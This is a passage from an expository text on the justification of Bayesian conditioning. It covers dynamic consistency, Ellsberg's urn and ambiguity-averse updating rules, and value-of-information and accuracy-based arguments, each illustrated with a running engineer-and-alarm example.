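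Some philosophers think there is nothing further to establish. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend what they call a time-slice view, on which the requirements of rationality apply to a person's state at a single moment. What the engineer should think in the afternoon depends on the evidence she has then, including her memories, and her morning credences have no authority of their own. On this view, the woman who has forgotten her spaghetti does nothing wrong when her credence drops to 0.1, since she no longer has the evidence that justified 0.99. The view also fits Christensen's comparison, because it puts the morning and afternoon engineer in much the same position as the couple who disagree about the rain.

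The difficulty for the time-slice view is how much it allows when combined with the freedom to choose a prior. Subjective Bayesians find no fault with the engineer's colleague, whose credence is about 0.14 after an alarm. The engineer might wake from a nap with his credences, having learned and forgotten nothing, and return to her own an hour later. If only the present moment counts, subjective Bayesians should find no fault with her either. A defender of the time-slice view can avoid this by holding that a given body of evidence supports only one credence, or a narrow range, but that means giving up most of the freedom to choose a prior. Otherwise the defender has to accept that such a person is odd and perhaps ineffective, but not irrational.

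To conclude that the napping engineer is irrational, a defender of conditioning must also assume that someone who made a plan in the morning, and has since learned only what the plan allowed for, should still prefer to carry it out. Lewis's betting argument doesn't establish this.

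## Dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule, from 1988

Dynamic consistency is the assumption that a person should stand by such a plan. Economists state it as a condition on her preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe it as the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

The assumption requires more than one ranking of acts. The engineer has one ranking in the morning and another in the afternoon, which may depend on whether she has heard the alarm. Savage's preference given an alarm is part of the morning ranking. Economists connect the rankings with two conditions.

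- Consequentialism: once the alarm has sounded, only what an act pays in the two alarm states matters to her. She is indifferent between acts that pay the same in those states, whatever they would have paid after silence.
- Dynamic consistency: if two acts pay the same after silence, she prefers one of them after an alarm exactly when she preferred it in the morning.

### From plans to the ratio formula

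For someone who maximises expected utility at both times, the proof takes a few lines. Take a hypothesis A and an event E with a prior above zero. Measure payoffs in units of utility, and suppose that evidence doesn't change what any consequence is worth to her. After learning E, she is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and some certain amount x, so x is her new credence in A. In the morning she compares two plans that both pay nothing if E is false. If E is true, one plan gives her the ticket and the other gives her x. She will be indifferent between the ticket and x after E, so dynamic consistency requires her to be indifferent between the plans now. The plan with the ticket is worth P(A and E), and the plan with the certain amount is worth xP(E). Therefore

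x = P(A and E)/P(E) = P(A|E).

In the engineer's case, 0.30 = 0.60x, so x is 0.5. Suppose she would move to 0.7 instead. After an alarm, she would rather have a ticket that pays $1 if there is a fault than 60 cents. But in the morning, a ticket she gets only if the alarm sounds is worth 30 cents to her, and 60 cents on the same condition is worth 36. She therefore plans to take the money, but takes the ticket when the alarm sounds. The same happens with any sum between 50 and 70 cents. Paying her an extra dollar if the alarm stays silent would add 40 cents to the value of both plans, so her choices would stay the same.

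Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, prove the converse, that an expected-utility maximiser who conditions is always dynamically consistent. They point out that the prior in the theorem is her own joint belief about the machine and the alarm. Suppose the manufacturer states that the alarm sounds with probability 0.75 if the machine is faulty and 0.5 if it is working. When she hears it, she raises her probability of a fault from 0.4 to 0.6. She appears to overreact, because the stated probabilities give 0.5. But if she privately thinks the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, conditioning gives 0.6 (0.36/0.60). An observer can tell whether she is overreacting or conditioning on her own beliefs only if he knows how she ranks bets on the machine and the alarm jointly.

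### Without assuming the sure-thing principle

The proof above assumes that the person already has a prior. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives the prior and the updating rule together. He starts with a person's ranking of acts when she has learned nothing and her ranking given each event she might learn. His axioms are dynamic consistency, consequentialism and, in essence, Savage's postulates without P2. If they hold, she maximises expected utility using a single probability measure conditioned on whatever she has learned, provided she didn't treat that event as virtually impossible. The measure is unique, and her utility is unique up to its zero and unit.

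Ghirardato can leave out P2, the formal version of Savage's sure-thing principle, because it follows from the two new conditions. Suppose that in the morning the engineer prefers $100 if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds to $45 if the alarm sounds, with nothing after silence in either case. By dynamic consistency, she still prefers the $100 bet after an alarm. By consequentialism, she would also prefer it after an alarm if both acts had promised $100 after silence. By dynamic consistency again, she must then prefer the $100 bet in the morning when both acts promise $100 after silence, as P2 requires. Lapied and Toquebeuf call the result a "folk theorem" of decision theory, since it circulated long before anyone wrote out a full proof.

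Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had already reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They dropped Savage's P2, kept his other axioms both before and after the evidence, and added dynamic consistency. They also allowed a person's ranking after E to depend on what she would have received if E had been false. Her bets must still reveal a single prior, which she must update by Bayes' rule. But she need not maximise expected utility, so she might be more averse to risk than that theory allows.

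The four acts below show how P4, which says that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event an agent prefers to bet on, can replace P2.

| Act | Faulty, alarm | Working, alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| b | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| a′ | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| b′ | $0 | $5 | $5 |

Suppose the engineer prefers a to b in the morning, meaning that if the alarm sounds, she would rather stake an extra $5 on a fault than on a working machine. Both acts pay $5 after silence, so by dynamic consistency she still prefers a after an alarm. If her afternoon ranking satisfies P4, she then also prefers a′ to b′, since only the sums have changed. These acts also pay $5 after silence, so dynamic consistency requires her to prefer a′ to b′ in the morning. Since a′ is a bet on "faulty or silent" and b′ is a bet on "working or silent", adding silence to both events has left their order unchanged.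 Savage needed P2 to prove this property.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people's choices lack this property. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 |
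| Black or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 |

People typically prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet with known chances, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion.

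Suppose that someone announces, after the draw, whether the ball is yellow, and that the person can wait for the announcement before betting $10 on red or black. If she hears "not yellow", consequentialism requires that her preference between red and black not depend on whether a yellow ball would have paid nothing or $10. If she now prefers red, she breaks her plan to end up with "black or yellow" when yellow pays $10. If she prefers black, she breaks her plan to bet on red when yellow pays nothing. Indifference would not match either of her earlier preferences. So she must violate consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

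In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory of such choices, called maxmin expected utility. A person has a set of priors and values each bet by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility. In the urn example, the set might contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. If every dollar is worth the same to her, the bet on red is worth $3.33 and the bet on black is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth $3.33, because there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth $6.67.

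### Whether unrealised outcomes matter

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that preferences like these are unacceptable. He represented a decision as a tree of choices and chance events and required that only consequences matter, so a person should end up with the same bets from any two trees that offer the same bets. He also assumed that she chooses in the remaining part of a tree as she would if it were the whole tree. In the urn example, betting before the announcement and betting after it offer the same final bets, and the choice that remains after "not yellow" is the same whatever yellow would have paid, so his conditions don't let that payoff affect her bet. Hammond showed that his conditions imply the sure-thing principle.

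Mark Machina replied in 1989 that to be a consequentialist is already to assume what Hammond wanted to prove. A consequentialist cuts the decision tree at the current choice, discards the rest and applies her original preferences to what remains. This is reasonable if the value of one branch never depends on the others, but someone who violates the sure-thing principle denies that. In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat for two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. After the toss, the losing child could argue that their mother still prefers tossing to giving the treat away, so she should toss again. The mother can answer that the loser has already had a chance.

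Hammond answered that anything that matters to a person belongs in the description of the consequences, so "a treat after a fair toss" differs from "a treat without one". This accounts for the mother's preference, but if every forgone outcome can become part of a consequence, his conditions no longer rule much out.

Machina's view can require people to let sunk costs affect their choices, which economics teachers tell students not to do. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein describe this problem in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), first circulated as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). Suppose a person holds no bet on yellow, but can pay $3 now so that a yellow ball will also pay $10. After the announcement, she will choose between red and black. With the set of priors above, paying and then betting on black is worth 6.67 − 3 = $3.67, and keeping the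 money and betting on red is worth $3.33, so she pays and plans to bet on black. If the fee were $4, she would refuse and plan to bet on red. After she hears "not yellow", she can't recover the $3 or win the extra $10. But if she is dynamically consistent, she bets on black because she paid, although she would have bet on red if she hadn't.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the fee affects only whether she pays, not how she bets afterwards. Even without a fee, her later bet would depend on whether a yellow ball would have paid her. Machina was writing about known chances. When a person facing known chances updates in his way, what she would have won can change her attitude to risk, but her probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Siniscalchi finds it more troubling that, at the urn, her beliefs about the colours have to change as well.

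### Updating a set of priors

A person who keeps consequentialism can condition every prior in her set on "not yellow". The probability of red becomes 1 if there are no black balls and stays at 1/3 if there are no yellow ones. The bet on red is still worth $3.33 and the bet on black is still worth nothing, so she bets on red, which breaks her plan to end up with "black or yellow".

If she doesn't foresee the change, it can lead to a sure loss. Suppose she holds the bet on "red or yellow" and can pay 10 cents for the right to switch from red to black after the announcement. She pays because she expects to switch to a bet worth $6.67. But when she hears "not yellow", she prefers to stay with red, and she ends up with her original bet and 10 cents less, whatever the colour of the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree with Siniscalchi that this is irrational.

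Conditioning every prior works better for a person who ranks two acts only when all her priors agree about them. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) reports that Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci showed that if this more cautious ranking satisfies both conditions, she has to update it by conditioning every prior. The trouble at the urn comes from then choosing by the worst case when the priors disagree, as they do about red and black.

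Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993 that she should instead keep only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn contains no yellow balls, so she keeps only the prior on which 60 balls are black. She now gives black a probability of 2/3 and bets on it. This preserves her plan to end up with "black or yellow" but breaks her plan to bet on red when yellow pays nothing. The rule also makes her certain that the urn never held a yellow ball, though her only evidence is one ball that wasn't yellow. Theorists have also proposed intermediate rules, which discard only some of the priors that fit the evidence poorly. Under any of these rules, she ranks red and black the same way after "not yellow" whichever plan she made, so she still can't carry out both plans.

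### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found in 2003 which sets of priors avoid the conflict for someone who conditions every prior. They call these sets rectangular. Given a list of possible evidence, a set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the evidence from one prior in the set with the conditional probabilities from another always gives a prior in the set. A person with a rectangular set can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones, as she can with a single prior. Economists have used this approach more than any other in applications.

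The set of priors for the urn is not rectangular if the evidence is "yellow" or "not yellow". A prior with no black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and a prior with no yellow balls gives red a probability of 1/3 conditional on "not yellow". Multiplying these probabilities gives red a probability of 1/9, but every prior in the set gives it 1/3. The set is rectangular if the evidence is only whether the ball is red.

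Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't ignore ordinary kinds of information just because they are inconvenient. When her set of priors isn't rectangular, she could instead enlarge it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the priors as the opinions of a group of experts and add new experts until they reach the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one.

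Enlarging the set removes the preferences that the theory was meant to explain in the urn example. The enlarged set contains a prior under which the ball is certainly red, because one original prior rules out yellow and another rules out black. This is a strange prior to include, since the person knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. With it in the set, a bet on "black or yellow" is worth nothing to her, while a bet on "red or yellow" is still worth $3.33. She now prefers "red or yellow", as she must if she is to bet on red after learning "not yellow".

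Another popular theory, the smooth ambiguity model, weights the priors and penalises bets whose value varies a lot across them. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) show in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that it can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency only under a condition similar to rectangularity.

### Choosing priors to fit the plan

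Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism and keep dynamic consistency for every set of priors. They require only that the act a person chose in advance is still among the best available after the evidence arrives. To meet this requirement, she conditions some of her priors and discards the rest. Which ones she discards depends on the options she had and the plan she chose.

In the example with the $3 fee, she pays and plans to bet on black. When she hears "not yellow", she drops every prior that gave black a probability below 1/6. Under the priors that remain, the updated probability of black is between 1/3 and 2/3. The bets on red and black are both worth $3.33 before the fee, so she can carry out her plan. If she doesn't pay, she keeps all her priors, and the updated probability of black is between 0 and 2/3.

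Hanany and Klibanoff show that she can't in general avoid this dependence by always keeping a single prior that makes red and black equally probable after "not yellow". In their example, she thinks the probability of black is between 1/4 and 5/12, so once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red is between 4/9 and 4/7. Suppose she can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 of the prize on either colour. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, she planned to bet on red, and she will do so only if all her remaining priors give red a probability of at least 19/36. If it would have paid the full prize, she planned to bet on black, and they must all give red at most 17/36. No prior satisfies both conditions, so she can't keep the same priors in both cases.

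Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to nearly all theories of ambiguity aversion. They defend it by arguing that no other way of updating serves a person better by her original preferences, so she would choose it if she had to adopt a rule in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the result extraordinary, because she draws different conclusions about the ball from the same announcement. They also think the rule is circular. She would normally use her updated beliefs to decide what to do, but here she has to know what she planned to do before she can work out her beliefs. Following the rule therefore amounts only to making the best plan and sticking to it.

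Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones and the rest yellow. A person can bet on red or black after hearing that the ball drawn isn't yellow. If a yellow ball would have paid the prize, betting on black is one of her best plans, and to preserve it under the Hanany–Klibanoff rule she discards every prior except the one that gives all three colours equal probability. If yellow would have paid nothing, she keeps the whole set of priors. The chances of red and black are therefore definite for her in the first case and ambiguous in the second. Her information is the same in both, whereas Ellsberg had described ambiguity as depending on the quality of a person's information.

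### Planning around a foreseen change

Siniscalchi himself gives up dynamic consistency. In his model, a person conditions every prior and knows in advance that she will bet on red after "not yellow". She takes this as given and chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. The economist Robert Strotz had applied the same idea in the 1950s to people whose tastes change over time. Siniscalchi (2011) gives the approach a foundation in which people rank whole decision trees, so an observer can infer what a person expects to do later from the options she would like to remove.

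Suppose this person can bet on "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" either before or after the announcement. If she bets now, she can have "black or yellow", worth $6.67, but if she waits, she will end up with "red or yellow", worth $3.33. She therefore bets now, and would pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing the announcement first. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed.

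Siniscalchi answers that the two options differ in more than information, because betting now also commits her. If she could commit to a plan before the announcement, hearing it would never leave her worse off, since she could plan to ignore it. He separates the two effects by changing the example so that, without the announcement, she can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone. The better of these is worth $3.33. With the announcement and a commitment, she could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which amounts to betting on "black or yellow" and is worth $6.67. The information is therefore worth $3.33 to her. But without a commitment she would bet on red after "not yellow", which would bring the value back down to $3.33, so her inability to commit exactly cancels the benefit.

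This is a good answer to the charge that she dislikes information, because she would gladly use it if she could trust herself to follow her plan. It is a weaker defence of her rationality, because the only thing that would stop her is a later preference that she already wants to resist.

### Embarrassment as a test

The 2009 exchange was largely about whether that matters. Both sides accepted Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational for a person if she would not regret it after having it explained to her without new information. Many people who judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts feel embarrassed when they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should feel the same once they see that this pattern leads to dominated choices, attention to sunk costs, avoidance of free information or beliefs that depend on plans.

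They suggest that people make these choices by misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who takes it, or can influence the result, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown chances. People then apply the same habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. Siniscalchi doubts that such mistakes explain the results of so many experiments, which used different groups of people and in some cases tried to rule the mistakes out.

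The sharpest disagreement was over commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may rationally throw away his cigarettes, because he can't reason himself out of the craving. But they argue that a person can change her set of priors and her rule for updating it if they lead her astray, since she made them to help her think. Siniscalchi replies that she has already had the chance to change them. If she has reflected and still wants to bet on red after "not yellow", he says, a theorist who calls this irrational is only expressing his own taste for dynamic consistency.

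Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity looks for options that do well under all her priors, and that this can legitimately make her choices depend on context. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the pioneers of the ambiguity literature with exposing a real weakness of the Bayesian method, its failure to explain what makes a belief reasonable.

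Siniscalchi's position also matters for conditioning outside the urn example. The engineer might reflect on her preference for 60 cents in the morning and for the ticket after an alarm, and stand by both. If a person's considered preferences are beyond criticism, the engineer isn't irrational either. A defender of conditioning who wants to criticise her has to treat dynamic consistency as a requirement on everybody, including people who see nothing wrong with violating it.

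### Justification or restatement

Is dynamic consistency a reason to condition, or only another way of describing it? For people who maximise expected utility the two are equivalent. The proof is short because dynamic consistency already assumes most of what has to be proved, namely that preference after an alarm is the same as Savage's preference given an alarm, a step that Savage's postulates left out. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the engineer's move to 0.7 has no reason to object when she chooses the ticket over 60 cents. Siniscalchi notes that her morning preferences concern what she would commit herself to, and her afternoon preferences what she will actually do. If these were the same, dynamic consistency would be a tautology.

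Still, dynamic consistency can't be just another name for conditioning, because it applies to people who have no single prior. In Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, it helps to show that a person must have a single prior. In Hanany and Klibanoff's theory, it leads someone with many priors to a rule that differs from conditioning every prior. It also gives the engineer a reason in the morning to plan to condition, because any other plan would sometimes give her, of two options, the one she values less.

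Dynamic consistency is closely connected to Lewis's argument. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010), Weinstein proves that, in his setting, a person is dynamically consistent exactly when no one can make a Dutch book against her. He considers someone who normally conditions but replaces her prior when events make it look badly wrong. If she rarely does this, any sure loss she is exposed to is small. She might think such a loss is worth accepting for the chance to correct a bad prior, but dynamic consistency gives her no way to weigh the loss against that chance.

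Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency, like van Fraassen's Reflection, is about beliefs. It relates what a person now thinks about the world to what she now thinks she will believe later. Theorists who assume she expects to learn exactly "yellow" or "not yellow" restrict the beliefs she can have now, and someone with other beliefs may be expecting other evidence. Hill (2020) concludes that economists have misstated the principle and that a better version doesn't conflict with ambiguity aversion. This seems most plausible for an investor whose future information is hard to list, but is harder to apply to a person at an urn who knows she will be told either "yellow" or "not yellow".

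Noor and Yang offer a less circular argument, which starts from conditions that don't mention a plan. They compare a person's preferences after a signal, such as an alarm, when she has been told different things about how reliable it is. Their main axiom is related to the sure-thing principle. For example, if an engineer would stop a machine after an alarm when she knew that the alarm was an old model, and also when she knew that it was a new one, she should stop it if a coin toss decided which model the factory installed, without her knowing the result. If she wouldn't, a bookmaker could charge her to switch from stopping the machine to running it, tell her the model and let her switch back.

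They impose three other conditions. First, the chance of an alarm in states where two acts give the same result doesn't affect her choice between them. Second, only the ratios of the chances matter, so an alarm that sounds a tenth as often in every state tells her the same thing when it sounds. Third, making a signal less informative moves her back towards her prior. Given enough possible signals, the conditions together imply that she updates by Bayes' rule, using the chances she was told. But Noor and Yang describe all the conditions except the main axiom as fairly obvious properties of Bayesian updating, so a critic of the rule could reject those conditions for the same reasons.

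Dynamic consistency is also plausible only with limits. Without them, it counts as irrational both the woman who has forgotten her spaghetti and the drinker who becomes sure that he can drive, and it rules out any change in tastes. A defender can restrict it to cases in which a person has learned something and nothing else about her has changed. It has strong appeal in those cases. When the alarm sounds, for example, the engineer's options have the outcomes she always knew they would have in the two alarm states, and she had already considered what she would want there.

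If she now wants something else, she may have noticed more than the alarm, in which case the restricted principle doesn't apply. Or she may have decided that her morning prior was a poor one. On the subjective view, that prior was no better supported than the one that would have led her to 0.7. Dynamic consistency requires her to keep the morning prior but gives her no reason to trust it.

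## Expected value and accuracy as reasons for conditioning, from 1967

An engineer who does trust her morning prior can use it to judge which updating plan will serve her best. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who will condition and then choose the option with the highest expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Savage had the core of this result in 1954, and in 1976 Peter Brown turned it into an argument for conditioning by comparing conditioning with every other way of responding to the same evidence.

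### What the alarm is worth

Suppose the engineer can take a bet that gains her 12 units of utility if the machine is faulty and loses her 10 if it is working. On her prior, the bet is worth 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.2, so she refuses it. After an alarm, her credence in a fault is 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. After silence, it is worth −4.5. If she can listen for the alarm before deciding, she will bet after an alarm and refuse after silence. This plan is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to her in the morning, while refusing straight away is worth 0.

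Good's theorem follows from adding the same products in a different order. Each product is the utility of an option in a state times her prior credence in that state, with one sum for the alarm and another for silence.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.30 × 12 − 0.30 × 10 = 0.6 | 0.10 × 12 − 0.30 × 10 = −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides now, she picks one row and gets its total. If she waits, she can pick the best entry in each column, and their sum can't be lower than any row's total. Conditioning makes her pick the best entry because her posterior expected utilities are the entries in that column divided by her prior credence in the evidence, and dividing doesn't change their order.

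The theorem assumes that listening is free and changes nothing else that matters to her. If listening cost her 1 unit, she would rather decide straight away. The theorem also assumes that she will condition on what she hears. Suppose instead that after an alarm her probability that the machine is faulty would be 0.7, and she is offered a bet that pays 10 if it is faulty and costs 15 if it is working. After an alarm she would take the bet, because she would then value it at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. By her prior, taking it after an alarm is worth 0.30 × 10 − 0.30 × 15 = −1.5, so in the morning she would pay up to 1.5 units not to hear the alarm.

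Brown's version covers all such plans. Whatever options a person will face, she expects to do at least as well by conditioning as by any other plan. If a plan departs from conditioning on evidence with a prior above zero, she expects to do strictly worse with it for some options, but not necessarily for all. The first bet, for example, is worth taking at any credence above 10/22, or about 0.45, so the engineer would take it after an alarm whether her credence was 0.7 or 0.5. If she knew she would face only this decision, she would have no practical reason to prefer one posterior to the other.

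The argument works again if she must be ready for many different bets. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is faulty, at a price drawn at random between 0 and 1, and she will buy it if the price is below her credence q. If the machine is faulty, she gains q − q²/2 on average, while someone who knew about the fault would always buy and gain 1/2 on average. The difference is (1 − q)²/2. If the machine is working, she loses q²/2 on average, while someone who knew would lose nothing. In both cases her shortfall is half the squared distance between her credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a working one. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that other measures of this kind correspond to other distributions of bets.

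### Expected accuracy

A person might want her credences to be close to the truth even if she never bets on them. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, use this aim in place of practical value. They prove that conditioning is the only updating plan a person should expect to leave her with the most accurate credences. Graham Oddie published a related argument in 1997.

Their proof requires the measure of accuracy to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared error meets this condition, as the proof for the quadratic scoring rule showed, but plain distance from the truth does not. Someone with credence 0.4 that the machine is faulty would expect a credence of x to have an error of 0.4 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × x = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 0. By that measure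 she should become certain, without learning anything, that the machine is working.

James Joyce gave a further reason for the condition, reported in *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013). Any credences that obey the laws of probability would be the only rational ones for a person who had learned that they match the objective chances. If a measure of accuracy led her to expect other credences to be more accurate, it would give her a reason to abandon the rational ones.

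The table applies squared error to the engineer's credence in a fault under two plans, conditioning and staying at 0.4 whatever she hears.

| State | Prior | Error if she conditions | Error if she stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 0.30 | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Working, alarm | 0.30 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Faulty, silence | 0.10 | (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 | 0.36 |
| Working, silence | 0.30 | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.16 |
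| Expected error | | 0.225 | 0.24 |

Greaves and Wallace's proof takes the possible evidence one item at a time. The expected error of a plan is

Σ_E P(E) × [Σ_s P(s|E) × error of Q_E in s],

where Q_E is the posterior that the plan assigns to E, and s runs over the states in which E is true. The part in square brackets is the error that someone with credences P(·|E) would expect Q_E to have. Because the measure is strictly proper, this is lowest when Q_E is P(·|E) itself. The same holds for every item on the list with a prior above zero, so a plan that departs from conditioning anywhere has a higher expected error overall.

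Departing from conditioning increases expected squared error. For each item of evidence, the increase is the prior credence in that evidence times the squared gap between the planned posterior and the conditional credence. Planning to move to 0.7 after an alarm and 0.25 after silence adds 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, for a total of 0.249. By her own prior, the engineer would expect to be more accurate if she ignored the alarm, which gives 0.24. Planning for 0.6 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence, which averages back to her prior, also gives 0.24.

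Miriam Schoenfield has shown that a plan other than conditioning can be the most accurate in expectation if the possible evidence doesn't form a partition. The proof that conditioning maximizes expected accuracy also covers only finitely many possible pieces of evidence. Kenny Easwaran extended it to infinitely many in *Expected Accuracy Supports Conditionalization—and Conglomerability and Reflection* (2013). In that setting the argument also supports conglomerability, the requirement that a person's credence in a hypothesis lie within the range of her credences in it given each possible piece of evidence.

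### Beating a plan in every state

An expected loss is a weaker reason to condition than a certain loss. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that people buy lottery tickets and pursue careers in the arts against the odds. This may be unwise, but it isn't inconsistent, and some of them do well. Some decision theorists also think a rational person may care about risk in ways that maximising an expectation rules out. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore look for an argument that needs neither an expectation nor a starting prior.

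They score the prior and the updating plan as a pair. The pair's error in a state is the prior's error there plus the error of the posterior that the plan assigns to the evidence the agent would receive there. They prove that if the plan doesn't condition on the prior, some pair that does condition has a smaller total error in every state. If a pair obeys the laws of probability and conditions, no other pair has a smaller total error in every state.

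Suppose the engineer keeps her prior and plans to move her credence in a fault to 0.7 after an alarm and 0.25 after silence. A rival prior and plan starts with credences of 0.36 in "faulty and alarm", 0.22 in "working and alarm", 0.11 in "faulty and silence" and 0.31 in "working and silence". Conditioning then gives a credence in a fault of about 0.62 after an alarm and 0.26 after silence. The table adds up the squared errors of the credences in the four states, before and after the evidence.

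| State | Engineer's pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| Working, alarm | 1.660 | 1.617 |
| Faulty, silence | 2.205 | 2.156 |
| Working, silence | 0.805 | 0.803 |

Pettigrew and Briggs adapt a proof by de Finetti. They treat the prior and all the planned posteriors as the coordinates of a single point. For each state, they make a second point by replacing the prior, and the posterior for the evidence received in that state, with the truth (1 for the true state and 0 for the others). The other posteriors stay the same. They show that the planned posteriors come from conditioning the prior exactly when the original point is the average of these second points, weighted by the prior credences in the states. If the posterior for "faulty" after an alarm is 0.5, the average for that coordinate is 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.5, as conditioning requires.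 If the posterior is 0.7, the average is 0.58 instead of 0.7.

A pair that doesn't condition therefore lies outside the region that the second points enclose. Moving it to the nearest point of the region brings it closer to every one of those points, and with squared error, the distance to each point measures the pair's error in the corresponding state. Other strictly proper measures have their own notions of distance, and the same step works for them. The resulting pair may still not condition, so the proof needs a further argument to reach one that does.

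Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in a subsidiary claim, that no other pair can match a conditioning pair in all states and beat it in some. Conditioning places no constraint on how to respond to evidence with a prior of zero. If the engineer has credence 0 that the alarm will play a tune, she can plan to become certain of silence if it plays one and still count as conditioning. A plan that differs only in becoming certain of the tune is more accurate in that state and equally accurate in the others. Nielsen shows that also requiring her to become certain of whatever she learns fixes the problem, and that the argument for conditioning then works.

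In *A non-pragmatic dominance argument for conditionalization*, an unpublished paper drafted in 2013, Williams had already tried to derive conditioning from accuracy by way of Reflection, without using expectations. Pettigrew later gave an accuracy argument for his principle that a prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors a person might have. If it isn't, there is another prior, and a replacement for each posterior, such that whichever posterior she ends up with, the new prior and the replacement posterior are together more accurate in every state than the original pair.

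These results show that the prior and plan are a bad combination, but not which of them to change. The engineer can keep her prior and plan for 0.5, or keep her plan for 0.7 and look for a prior that leads to it. Greaves and Wallace's argument is more specific because it takes the prior as given, but for the same reason it matters only to someone with grounds to rely on her prior.

### Whether the measures measure accuracy

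Defenders of the theorems count it as a strength that they hold for a wide range of accuracy measures. Peter Lewis and Don Fallis argue in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that this strength is illusory, because some of the measures give wrong results in ordinary cases.

Suppose Tom is the murderer, and a detective has credence 1/7 that he did it, 3/7 that Dick did and 3/7 that Harry did. She learns only that Harry is innocent, so she conditions and moves to 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick. Her total squared error rises from 54/49 (about 1.10) to 18/16 (about 1.13). Lewis and Fallis find this absurd, since she has ruled out a false hypothesis and learned nothing misleading. With ten innocent suspects, each three times as credible to her as the murderer, her error starts at 1.03, rises as she clears them one by one, and falls to zero only when she clears the last.

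They propose a constraint called Elimination, under which a person's accuracy must improve when she rules out a false hypothesis and keeps her credences in the others in the same proportions. They accept that the detective expected her error to fall, but object that a function can be strictly proper without measuring accuracy. For example, squared error remains strictly proper if it gives a million times more weight to whether squirrels eat nuts than to anything else, but nobody has a reason to minimise error weighted that way.

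One familiar measure, the negative logarithm of a person's credence in whichever hypothesis on the list is true, satisfies Elimination. Conditioning on true evidence never lowers that credence, so it never makes her less accurate by this measure. The measure is also strictly proper, so Greaves and Wallace's proof works with it. But accuracy theorists also want to show that credences should obey the laws of probability, which requires scoring credences in compound propositions such as "Tom or Dick did it". Lewis and Fallis show that the standard ways of extending squared error, the logarithm and a third measure to such propositions all violate Elimination. They conclude that no measure in the literature can support both arguments. This is a bigger problem for Pettigrew and Briggs than for Greaves and Wallace, because the dominance theorem relies on a measure that adds up errors over every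 proposition.

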